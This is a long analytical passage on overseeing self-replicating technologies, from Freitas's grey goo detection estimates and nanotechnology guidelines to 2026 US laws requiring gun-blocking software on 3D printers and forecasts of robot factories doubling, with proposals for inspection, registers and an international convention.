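In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered the case in which prevention has failed and replicators are already feeding on living things. He calculated how fast they could spread and what signs would reveal them. The simplest replicator he considered plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. Its descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours if nothing else limited them.

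Replicators carried by the wind from a single release site would need about a month to reach the whole Earth. An attacker could shorten this to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in two or three litres of petrol. For the whole mass of living things, this comes to

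5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^23 joules.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10^16 more watts, about a thousand times the power humanity generated in 2000. At that rate the heat would take about 20 months (5 × 10^7 seconds) to escape. Replicators that worked faster would heat the Earth more, which would make them easier to detect, and they would eventually boil or burn their food.

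Freitas also considered replicators that grow at full speed until they have heated the Earth to an average of 27°C, then slow down to hold it there. Starting from one machine and doubling every 100 seconds, they would reach 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the living mass on Earth, in under three hours if they could spread fast enough. The 17 doublings needed to consume the rest would take about seven months, because the replicators would have to limit the heat they produce. Almost all of the warning time would therefore come after they were already everywhere.

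The computer scientist Hal Finney objected within days of the paper's appearance. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he called the 20-month case absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York long before they noticed four degrees of warming. More seriously, he pointed out that the warning time depends on how wasteful the replicators are. Plants already release less heat than Freitas assumed, and someone designing a stealthy replicator would try to do better. The time spent at the heat limit shrinks in proportion:

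| Heat released per kilogram built | Basis for the figure | Time at the limit of 27°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | Freitas's assumption | about 7 months |
| 38 MJ | Plants | about 3 months |
| 10 MJ | Finney's example | about 3 weeks |
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's theoretical minimum | about 5½ hours |

Freitas did not expect early designs to come near the minimum, because he thought replicators able to digest every kind of living matter would need complex and wasteful chemistry. He may be right about the first designs, but a surveillance system would have to work against later ones too.

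Very slow replicators would produce too little heat for satellites to detect. They would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas put at 0.4 to 10 per cent of the living mass a year. They would therefore need many years, and he proposed looking for them by sampling soil, sea and air directly.

Some replicators would be hard to detect by their heat. Freitas described airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and could darken the whole sky in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them when they blocked about 1 per cent of it, only three and a half hours before complete darkness. Sensitive dust monitors, of a kind that did not yet exist, might extend the warning to about 14 hours. Freitas imagined cleaning the air from a million launch sites, each with 88 kilograms of flying robots that would drag fine nets through it. One sweep would take about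 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the robots had finished. The clean-up could still succeed, because the replicators grow much more slowly once they block their own light.

### What Freitas wanted governments to do

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves. Software simulations could continue, as could work on replicators that depend on broadcast instructions. He also recommended using geostationary satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots. Finally, he called for a long-term research programme on defences, leading eventually to sampling for replicators on land, at sea and in the air.

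The satellites are the most practical of these. A local hot spot should show up well before the whole planet warms, and Freitas noted that existing programmes for monitoring climate and land use could be extended to look for one. But as Finney pointed out, detecting an outbreak does not stop it. Freitas also calculated that 10^21 microscopic robots, deployed to protect plants and animals, could inspect every complex cell on Earth once a year, spending about 100 seconds on each cell. Finney replied that such robots would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built them.

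The defence would also need governing. Joy thought such a shield too dangerous to deploy. A fleet that can enter every living cell and destroy what it identifies as hostile could do terrible damage if it made mistakes or someone took control of it. Freitas preferred defensive robots that do not replicate, which would keep their number fixed. But a government would then have to manufacture and position all of them before the first attack.

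### Whether replication is the right thing to regulate

By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis. He and Phoenix argued that molecular factories do not need free-living replicators, and that weapons made in such factories were a greater concern than the replicators because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. They still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

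The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology likewise thought that grey goo could not arise by accident. To become grey goo, a machine would need to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprint and computer, break down whatever it found into simple chemicals, and build copies of itself from them. A factory fabricator can do only the last of these, and someone would have to combine all five on purpose. The Center saw almost no military or commercial reason to do so, but it worried about blackmailers and hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

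Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* goes further, using an example of two factories. One makes tiny blocks from acetylene gas and assembles them into products. It cannot copy itself, because its block-making machinery is too complicated to be built from blocks. The other buys the blocks ready-made and only assembles them. It does perhaps a tenth as much work, but it can copy itself, because it could be made entirely of blocks. Both can make the same range of products, yet a hostile government would learn far more from capturing the acetylene factory, which can also build the block-assembling kind. The commentary concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a measure of the risk of accidents or abuse.

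The example shows that a rule aimed only at replicators would catch the less dangerous machine. But "essentially worthless" is too strong, because replication still affects how an overseer can track the machines. An overseer could track the acetylene factories with a register, but for the block-assembling ones would do better to count the cassettes of blocks. A sensible licence would therefore depend on what a machine can make as well as whether it can copy itself.

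Freitas and Merkle similarly propose dividing molecular machines by risk. They compare them to fireworks and explosives, which range from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons under international treaties. Foraging replicators would be illegal, while factories that depend on supplied materials and instructions would face lighter rules. This division avoids banning a whole technology because of its worst form, but regulators would have to notice when someone turns a permitted machine into a forbidden one.

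### After the technology failed to arrive

The Guidelines changed as the fear of grey goo faded. In 2004 Neil Jacobstein, who led the revisions, rewrote them as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The sixth draft, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), presents the main risk of molecular factories as what people could make with them, such as large quantities of cheap weapons. Jacobstein also admits that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get the Guidelines accepted. Companies selling nanoparticles in 2006 had little reason to adopt rules about replicators, which none of them was trying to build.

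Jacobstein thought that productive molecular systems might take more than a decade to mature. The draft lists laboratory certificates, random inspections, compulsory insurance and stiff penalties as ways to enforce later versions, but after twenty years there is still no molecular factory to inspect. Foresight meanwhile turned to more immediate work. According to its page on *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, it joined the American advisory group to an international standards committee in July 2005. The committee's working groups dealt with terminology, measurement, health and safety, and the specification of materials.

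The long wait for molecular factories has affected the three plans differently. The design safeguards cost almost nothing to keep on file, though nobody knows whether they would work in a real machine. A world authority would have needed staff and money for years without any factories to regulate. Infrared satellites would have been useful all along, because they can also track vegetation, changes in land use and the climate.

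## 3D printers that print their own parts and the attempt to police them by software

While molecular factories remained theoretical, 3D printers that make some of their own parts became cheap and common. In 2005 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started the RepRap project to design a 3D printer that could print parts for more 3D printers. Millions of 3D printers now exist. In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make new printers block attempts to print guns, but neither law restricts printing more printers.

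### A printer that anyone could copy

A RepRap builds solid objects by melting a plastic thread and laying it down in thin layers. In May 2008, the first RepRap built around parts printed by another RepRap made a part for a third machine within minutes of being assembled.

Not counting fasteners, the first version of RepRap could print about 48 per cent of its own parts, all of them plastic. The parts it could not print, called vitamins, included steel rods, motors, the heated nozzle and all the electronics, and a person had to assemble the machine. The vitamins were ordinary goods that many shops sold for other purposes. No supplier could therefore have stopped RepRap by refusing to sell motors, whereas a supplier could halt replication on the Moon by holding back tungsten.

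Bowyer published the RepRap design under a free licence that let anyone build, change or sell the machine. His team estimated that about 4,500 existed after two and a half years. Hobbyists then founded companies, including MakerBot, which began in New York in 2009 and drew on RepRap for its first kits, and the Czech firm Prusa Research, which runs hundreds of its own printers to make parts for the printers it sells. Most large manufacturers mould their plastic parts instead, because moulding is faster. The market therefore started with self-copying but grew mainly through ordinary factories.

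Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, estimates in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) that the number of printers worldwide rose from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, doubling about every two years. The estimate is rough because nobody keeps a register of printers.

### Why legislators turned to the printer

Police call a homemade gun without a serial number a ghost gun, because they cannot trace it. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group behind California's bill, says recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists recent cases, including that of a San Jose teenager whose bedroom held two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

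California already bans unlicensed people from printing guns, but the police often learn of a printed gun only when they seize it. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted to stop the guns "at the source". Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, said in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that blocking technology could be "a complete game changer".

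It is hard to tell how many of these guns are printed. Federal authorities received about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but did not count the printed ones separately. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports that recoveries of ghost guns of all kinds in the state fell by 23 per cent from 2021 to 2023. New state and federal rules on unfinished gun parts in 2022 may have contributed to the fall. People can get around those rules by printing, so printed guns could be spreading even while the total falls.

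### What the bills require

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had wanted software to limit what people could design for molecular factories. The state bills attempt something similar for machines that people already own. They differ over who would run the system:

| | New York | California | Washington (House Bill 2321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law since 27 May 2026; sales rule not yet in force | Law since 26 September 2026; sales rule not yet in force | Died in March 2026 |
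| **Who sets the standard** | Division of Criminal Justice Services, advised by a working group | Department of Justice, once a private body has published a standard | Attorney general |
| **Who certifies the software** | Left to future rules | Manufacturers, if the department chooses | Manufacturers, under penalty of perjury |
| **Who keeps the list of forbidden files** | The division, or a body it chooses, if it creates a list | Nobody named | Attorney general |
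| **Machines covered** | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Printers | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines |

New York's restrictions on 3D printer sales may never take effect. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires the state to convene a working group within 90 days and gives the group a year to recommend standards. If the group finds the technology infeasible, no rules follow until it reverses that finding. Otherwise, the responsible state division has nine months to write the rules. The sales ban, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), starts a year later. The full process could take about three years. The ban exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general has approved the sale.

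California's bill weakened as it moved through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), an early version had the state certify the detection software, and a later one let manufacturers vouch for their own printers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the state's requirements and sales ban depend on a standard for blocking technology from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. From July 2027, the Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published one. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

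Committee staff had heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028, which would mean California's ban starts around the middle of 2031. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* speculates that senators left the decision to ASTM because voting against a gun-safety bill on technical grounds would have looked bad. A private committee can now prevent the law from taking effect by doing nothing.

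The strictest bill was the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), which would have banned sales of printers without blocking software after July 2027 and made a company's violation a felony. It never left its first committee, and BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on 12 March. Twelve days later, the governor signed HB 2320, a separate bill that regulates gun-making and gun files but not printer software, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill* (2026).

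### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A print job passes through several programs, and a check could be added to more than one of them:

1. The user draws or downloads a three-dimensional model.
2. A program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and turns them into movement instructions for the printer.
3. The checking software compares the model, or the instructions, with a library of forbidden designs and looks for altered versions of them.
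4. If the resemblance is close enough, the software rejects the job.
5. Otherwise the printer's built-in software, its firmware, carries out the instructions.

Washington's bill described three ways to do the check. The firmware could screen every set of instructions that reaches the printer. The printer could instead accept work from only one slicer, which would screen the models. Or several approved slicers could each send the printer a digital proof of identity. Checking in the slicer is easier because the slicer has the whole shape, while the firmware would have to reconstruct it from thousands of nozzle movements.

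Comparing shapes is an established technique. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that sells shape-comparison software, told ABC News that "geometric search is mature". But finding similar shapes in a parts catalogue is easier than finding them when a user is trying to hide them. Public Safety Committee staff looked for existing performance standards for gun-detection software and found none.

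Any such software also needs a threshold for how closely an object can resemble a forbidden part before it is blocked. Suppose that people start a million print jobs in a day and 100 of them are gun parts. Software that catches 90 per cent of the gun parts and blocks one in a thousand innocent jobs would stop 90 gun parts and about 1,000 other objects. A stricter threshold would catch more gun parts, but it would also block more harmless objects such as brackets and toys. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever forbidden jobs are rare.

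### Altered shapes and innocent parts

A coalition of technology and civil rights groups, quoted by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, argues that it takes very little skill to change a model enough to escape detection. A user could also divide a part into pieces that look harmless separately, or reshape it by hand after printing. One successful change could spread online as quickly as the original file did. Whoever maintains the library would have to find each new version and send an update to every printer or slicer, much as antivirus companies do.

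Software trained to recognise gun parts in general would depend less on a list of known designs, but would flag more harmless parts by mistake. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that tubes, brackets and levers can resemble gun parts. Their function depends on what a person later attaches to them, which the file may not show.

The supporters' best reply is that the filter doesn't have to stop everyone. A teenager who downloads a popular design and presses "print" may give up when the printer refuses. The June draft of California's bill allowed for this by barring the state from requiring a perfect detection rate. The filter's value depends on how many people who print guns are casual users, and on how long it would keep stopping them after someone publishes an altered file that gets past it. None of the legislative analyses estimates either.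 Although Decker's association supports the laws, he told ABC News that "it's not going to work" and called the effort mainly a political statement.

### Why copiers can recognise banknotes

Many colour copiers already detect a pattern of five small rings printed on many banknotes and will not copy a page that has it. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation. Some image-editing programs use a separate detection system, which a group of central banks supplies and manufacturers have adopted voluntarily.

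This works because the central bank designs the notes and can put a mark on every one, and there are few enough designs to list them all. A forger also has to keep the note's appearance, because a forgery that looks different is worthless.

A gun part only has to work, so its shape can vary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that firearms "aren't a highly specific design like paper currency" and that the software would face an endless supply of variations. People who publish gun files also wouldn't add a mark that makes printers reject them. Matching may work better for the small devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, because each has to fit an existing model of pistol, which gives its designer less freedom to change the shape. California's law covers these devices as well as guns.

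### Open firmware and the scanning of designs

Many hobby printers run Marlin, a free firmware that grew out of the RepRap community. Anyone can change and reinstall it, so an owner could delete the check. Washington's bill required blocking that even a user "with significant technical skill" could not defeat, and firmware that owners can edit could hardly meet that standard.

A manufacturer could lock the printer so that it accepts only firmware the company has digitally signed. Owners would then lose the freedom to repair and improve their machines, a freedom RepRap depended on. EFF warned that California's first draft would also have tied customers to the manufacturer's slicer. The owner of a locked printer can still replace its control board with an open one. The June draft would have made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns, but the final act contains no such offence.

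Privacy is a separate objection. The coalition argues that a printer's processor is too weak for the comparison, so every design would have to go through the manufacturer's servers. This claim seems too strong, because slicers usually run on a computer that could store a coded version of the library. But then anyone could test altered gun files at home until one passed. A central server could detect repeated attempts, but only by examining everyone's designs, including confidential prototypes and medical devices. Once such a system exists, a government could add other forbidden objects to the library.

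The library is also sensitive, since a complete collection of working gun files would help the people the law is meant to stop. New York lets manufacturers, software vendors and experts use its library but forbids them to pass on the contents. In California, people who maintain a library solely to develop or test blocking technology are protected from civil suits over distributing gun files.

Other critics reject the idea of regulating the tool. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* quotes David Tobin, who runs the Community Manufacturing Initiative, as saying that the state should enforce its existing laws against making guns. Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* makes a similar complaint: "We don't require table saws to scan wood for weapon shapes." But a table saw needs a skilled user, while a printer can turn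 a downloaded file into a part for someone who has never made anything. That is a fair reason to treat printers separately, but it doesn't make detection more accurate.

Courts may have to decide whether requiring blocking software on 3D printers violates free speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the software was arguably functional rather than expressive, which would weaken a free speech challenge, but it found the law on computer code unsettled.

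### Machines already sold and machines nobody sells

Neither law requires anyone to modify a printer they already own. If the number of printers worldwide keeps growing at its average rate since 2012, it will rise from 3 million in 2026 to about 8 million by mid-2029, around the time New York's ban could start. Most of the additional printers would have no blocking. They will also last, because an owner can often print a replacement for a broken plastic part.

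The bans cover second-hand sales. New York's applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer without blocking software, with no exception for old ones. California's covers any sale or transfer for payment, and the legislature dropped an earlier exemption for private resale of older machines. A Californian could still keep an old printer or give it away. Enforcing the rule against private sellers would be difficult without a register of printer owners, and buyers could also drive to Nevada to get an unblocked printer.

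A homemade printer avoids the sales bans, which apply when a printer changes hands. Someone with an unblocked machine can print the plastic parts for another, buy motors and a control board, and install open firmware. Printer parts would be even harder to block than gun parts, because they are mostly brackets, clamps and gears. A state could instead regulate the control boards, but similar boards run many other machines, and a general-purpose microcontroller can do the same job.

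## Robot factories that build robot factories

Factories run entirely by robots might eventually copy themselves without the human assembly and shop-bought motors that a RepRap printer needs. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this possibility in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they labelled a rough research note. In their scenario, robot factories build more and better robot factories, until the number of robots in the world doubles every few weeks or even days. No such factory exists, and their scenario depends on AI first learning to control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

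### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate office work before manual work, because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. In their first stage, AI therefore directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone while an AI system advises on each task and coordinates the rest of the site. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, a factor of three from running firms better, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because the number of people is limited.

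In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, including those who make robots. The factories would reproduce together through what NASA's team called unit growth, though no single robot would copy itself.

In the third stage the machines shrink, because small things are faster to build, until they resemble the molecular factories that Drexler imagined.

### How long the first doubling would take

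Davidson and Hadshar estimated the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it. The first asks how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of buildings and machinery ÷ value added per year

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using buildings and machinery worth $5.4 trillion. At that rate, it takes about two years to add as much value as the buildings and machinery are worth. The note gives both figures in billions and inverts the formula, but its answer is right. The formula leaves out labour costs, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

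The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that factory space is available to rent, and doubling the number of robots would eventually require doubling the number of factories. Finishing a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive and may be impossible. These costs lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers shorten it to about one year.

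Both methods are crude. The first counts all of US manufacturing, including plants that make food and medicine, which cannot simply switch to making machine tools. It also omits the mines and power stations that would have to grow with the factories. The note gives inconsistent estimates, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### Faster doublings and physical limits

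Later doublings could be quicker because manufacturers learn from experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, based on figures for other industries.

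Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is their figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The robot population grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so physical limits must eventually slow the growth.

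Davidson and Hadshar think the main limit is energy. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. The limit is so distant that it would hardly help an overseer. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, almost as much as all its land, and people would surely object long before that.

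Davidson and Hadshar suggested that the shortest time in which robots could double their numbers is days or weeks. They based this limit on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

### Objections from both directions

A reader commenting on a reposted copy of *The Industrial Explosion* called its estimates "systematically too slow". The reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, when the cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast machines can go. A co-author conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that the true limit might also be slower, because fruit flies cannot rebuild an economy.

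The same reply contains a stronger objection from the other side. The estimates assume that robot factories put everything they make into further growth, whereas people today consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, each doubling would take about five years instead of one.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used better data, from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He used a method that von Neumann devised to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested all its output. The result was again a doubling about every year. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) allows for the cost of robots and computing, harder mining and construction delays, and estimates a doubling time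 of nine months to 1.2 years. When people consume a plausible share of the output, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years.

The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. Governments might therefore see investment shift towards heavy industry for a few years before growth reaches its full rate.

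All these calculations assume AI that can do any human job, which Binder says current systems are not close to. He argues that a few tasks AI couldn't do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This holds only if those people can learn the job and live near it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The same seems true of Davidson and Hadshar's note.

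### Drexler's alternative

Drexler accepts that AI will transform manufacturing, but he thinks the image of robots building robots is wrong. In *Toward deep automation*, he calls humanoids costly, clumsy and slow. Factories already do most of their work with simpler machines that repeat a single motion, and he expects advanced factories to do the same.

He gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A manufacturer could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or pass each product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. At equal speed, both arrangements produce the same amount. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the simple devices produce 1,000 times as much for the same money.

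The hard part is designing and building 1,000 different devices. Drexler expects AI to design them and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. Assembling a new production line would still take dexterity, but each line has to be assembled only once and may then run millions of times. As an early sign, he cites a Chinese company that used AI in its engineering. Its head claimed that this had cut the cost of a chess-playing robot arm to $1,000, when the product had been on course to sell for about $40,000.

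Davidson and Hadshar also expect specialised machines to dominate eventually, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They think many of the first robots will be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies.

Even so, overseers' work would change in Drexler's version, because a register of humanoid robots would miss most of the productive capacity. Overseers would do better to track machine tools and orders for new production lines. Each line would be easier to inspect than a humanoid, because its layout shows what it makes and the owner would have to rebuild it to make something else. A humanoid's operator, or a hijacker, could give it a different job overnight by changing its software.

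The designs would be harder to control. Once an AI system has designed a production line for machine tools, anyone with the file and a well-equipped workshop could start building it. Blocking such files would be at least as difficult as blocking files for printer parts.

### Robots and factories in 2026

Factories in 2026 are closer to Drexler's description than to a hall full of humanoids, but people still design, build and maintain them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production of arms, a mature business, had been doubling every eight years. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing because they could do little useful work.

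By the time of a call with analysts in mid-2026, Tesla had not publicly disclosed a verified production unit of its Optimus humanoid from its new line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The company was installing its first Optimus production lines in a former car plant in California. Elon Musk told analysts that Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product to scale up, partly because it had no existing supply chain. The largest producer of humanoids was Unitree, a Chinese company that sells a child-sized model for around $13,500.

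Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

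These projections mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. If they are right, the first millions of capable robots will come from large factories staffed by people. Governments can already inspect these factories, so that early period would be a good time to start a register.

### What an inspectorate could cover

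The following example is illustrative. Suppose there are 1,000 robot factories and an inspectorate that can examine all of them once a year. The number of factories doubles every year. The inspectorate grows by 20 per cent a year, which would be fast for a public body. After ten years it can examine

1,000 × 1.2^10 ≈ 6,200 factories

out of 1,024,000, or 0.6 per cent. Unlike the inspectorate in the first section, this one grows exponentially, but it still falls behind because its rate of growth is lower.

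The result depends heavily on the disputed doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Factories after ten years | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Binder, factories running non-stop | 10.3 million | 0.06% |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar | 1,024,000 | 0.6% |
| 2.2 years | Binder, slower case with consumption | about 23,400 | 27% |
| 5 years | One-fifth of output reinvested | 4,000 | 100% |

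An inspectorate growing at 20 per cent a year can keep up if the factories take at least 3.8 years to double. Whether ordinary inspection can work may therefore depend more on how much of the factories' output their owners reinvest than on engineering. A tax or rule that diverted output to consumers would slow the growth, but competing firms and countries would have strong reasons to avoid it.

Inspecting a random sample of 6,200 factories would show how common an offence is, provided that the inspectorate has a complete list to draw from, but it would be a poor way to find rare offenders. If ten factories among the million were secretly making weapons, there would be a 94 per cent chance that inspectors visited none of them in a given year. To find those ten, the inspectorate would need information from every site, such as automatic readings of power use and output from sealed meters.

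Delay also matters far more when growth is fast. Over six months, 1,000 factories would become about 1,400 if their number doubled yearly, but 64,000 if it doubled monthly. An emergency law that took six months to pass could probably still work in the first case but not the second.

### A convention agreed in advance

Governments could save time by settling beforehand when they will meet and what they will discuss. In a separate working note, Forethought proposed an international convention for what it calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes technology advance much faster. The convention would deal mainly with AI, but also with resources useful to automated industry.

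Under the plan, a panel of leading experts would decide when the world had crossed a threshold, using technical benchmarks, figures for AI investment and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

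Delegates would spend the month drafting treaties. Some would restrict AI development, perhaps indirectly by limiting energy use. Others would address new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The treaties most relevant to robot factories would cover natural resources: deuterium from seawater for fusion power, the ocean surface for solar panels, and resources in space. These rules would apply regardless of who owned the robots.

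Forethought argues that a declared threshold would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians and the public could respond to. Delegates would also know more than anyone does now and could get advice from better AI. Researchers would have a reason to draft treaties early because they would know the meeting was coming.

One objection is that a country in the lead has little reason to stop. Forethought replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it, and that political leaders may themselves fear what the explosion would do to their position. It has a weaker answer to the worry that nobody could enforce the treaties once the United States had pulled far ahead. It suggests that the United States might comply anyway, which is only a hope, or that the treaties might place further AI development under an international project,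 which would require the United States to give up its lead.

The usefulness of the pause also depends on how fast AI advances. If AI went from the threshold to overwhelming power within days, delegates would arrive too late, while a slow change would leave time for ordinary diplomacy. Forethought considers an acceleration over months or a few years most likely. It suggests that the pause could begin automatically if governments agreed on the details beforehand. Even so, a month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Forethought's examples of a successful treaty, took more than a decade.

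One reader of the proposal asked what would happen if the explosion never came, or if the panel declared it early because AI had passed some benchmark. The reader also suspected that some countries would make generous promises because they never expected to have to keep them. The worry about benchmarks is reasonable. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. A committee might well have picked that as a sign of an intelligence explosion, even though no robot factory was building another.

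For robot factories, a second trigger based on physical industry would make more sense. Governments could track how many new machine tools go to factories that make machine tools, or how much electricity unstaffed plants use. The pause would also have to cover construction, because halting AI development would not stop factories that already work. If the number of factories doubled every year, it would grow by only about 6 per cent a month, so delegates could take longer to negotiate rules for industry than rules for AI.

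Forethought calls writing the rules now the most compelling alternative to planning a convention, but it prefers to wait for better information and says that planning a convention would encourage early regulation anyway. The two approaches work well together for industry, since governments could set up registers and meters now and leave the limits on growth to the convention. The proposal's author does not currently plan to develop it further.

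### Energy, land, chips and minerals

An overseer that controlled an input every robot factory needs would not have to inspect every factory. The best inputs to control are hard to replace and come from few suppliers.

Electricity meets the first condition. Generation is slow to expand, grid companies already meter their customers, and a government could limit new connections. But the same grid supplies homes and hospitals. Factories could also install their own solar panels, although large arrays would be visible to satellites. The energy source also affects how fast the economy grows. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. In the inspection example, this slower doubling alone would raise the share of factories inspected from 0.6 to 19 per cent.

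The factories themselves are unlikely to run short of land. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 10 square kilometres. Planning permission is still useful because it lets an authority refuse a factory, or attach conditions, before anyone builds it, but a company can go elsewhere. Binder expects that if one American state kept the robots out, the factories would move to a neighbouring state.

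Advanced chips look more promising as a control point. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought the difficulty of doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck on growth. Binder disagreed, because chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs and more investment could expand their production. Both could be right about different things. Like a vitamin part, an input can be a small share of the cost and still be a good control point if only a handful of companies can make it.

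But chip smuggling would be a serious problem. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* implies that one server with eight AI processors could run about 30 humanoid robots continuously, though the computing needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. At that rate, a thousand smuggled servers might run 30,000 robots. Chip controls would also work less well on Drexler's production lines, which need a lot of computing to design but much less to repeat the same motions.

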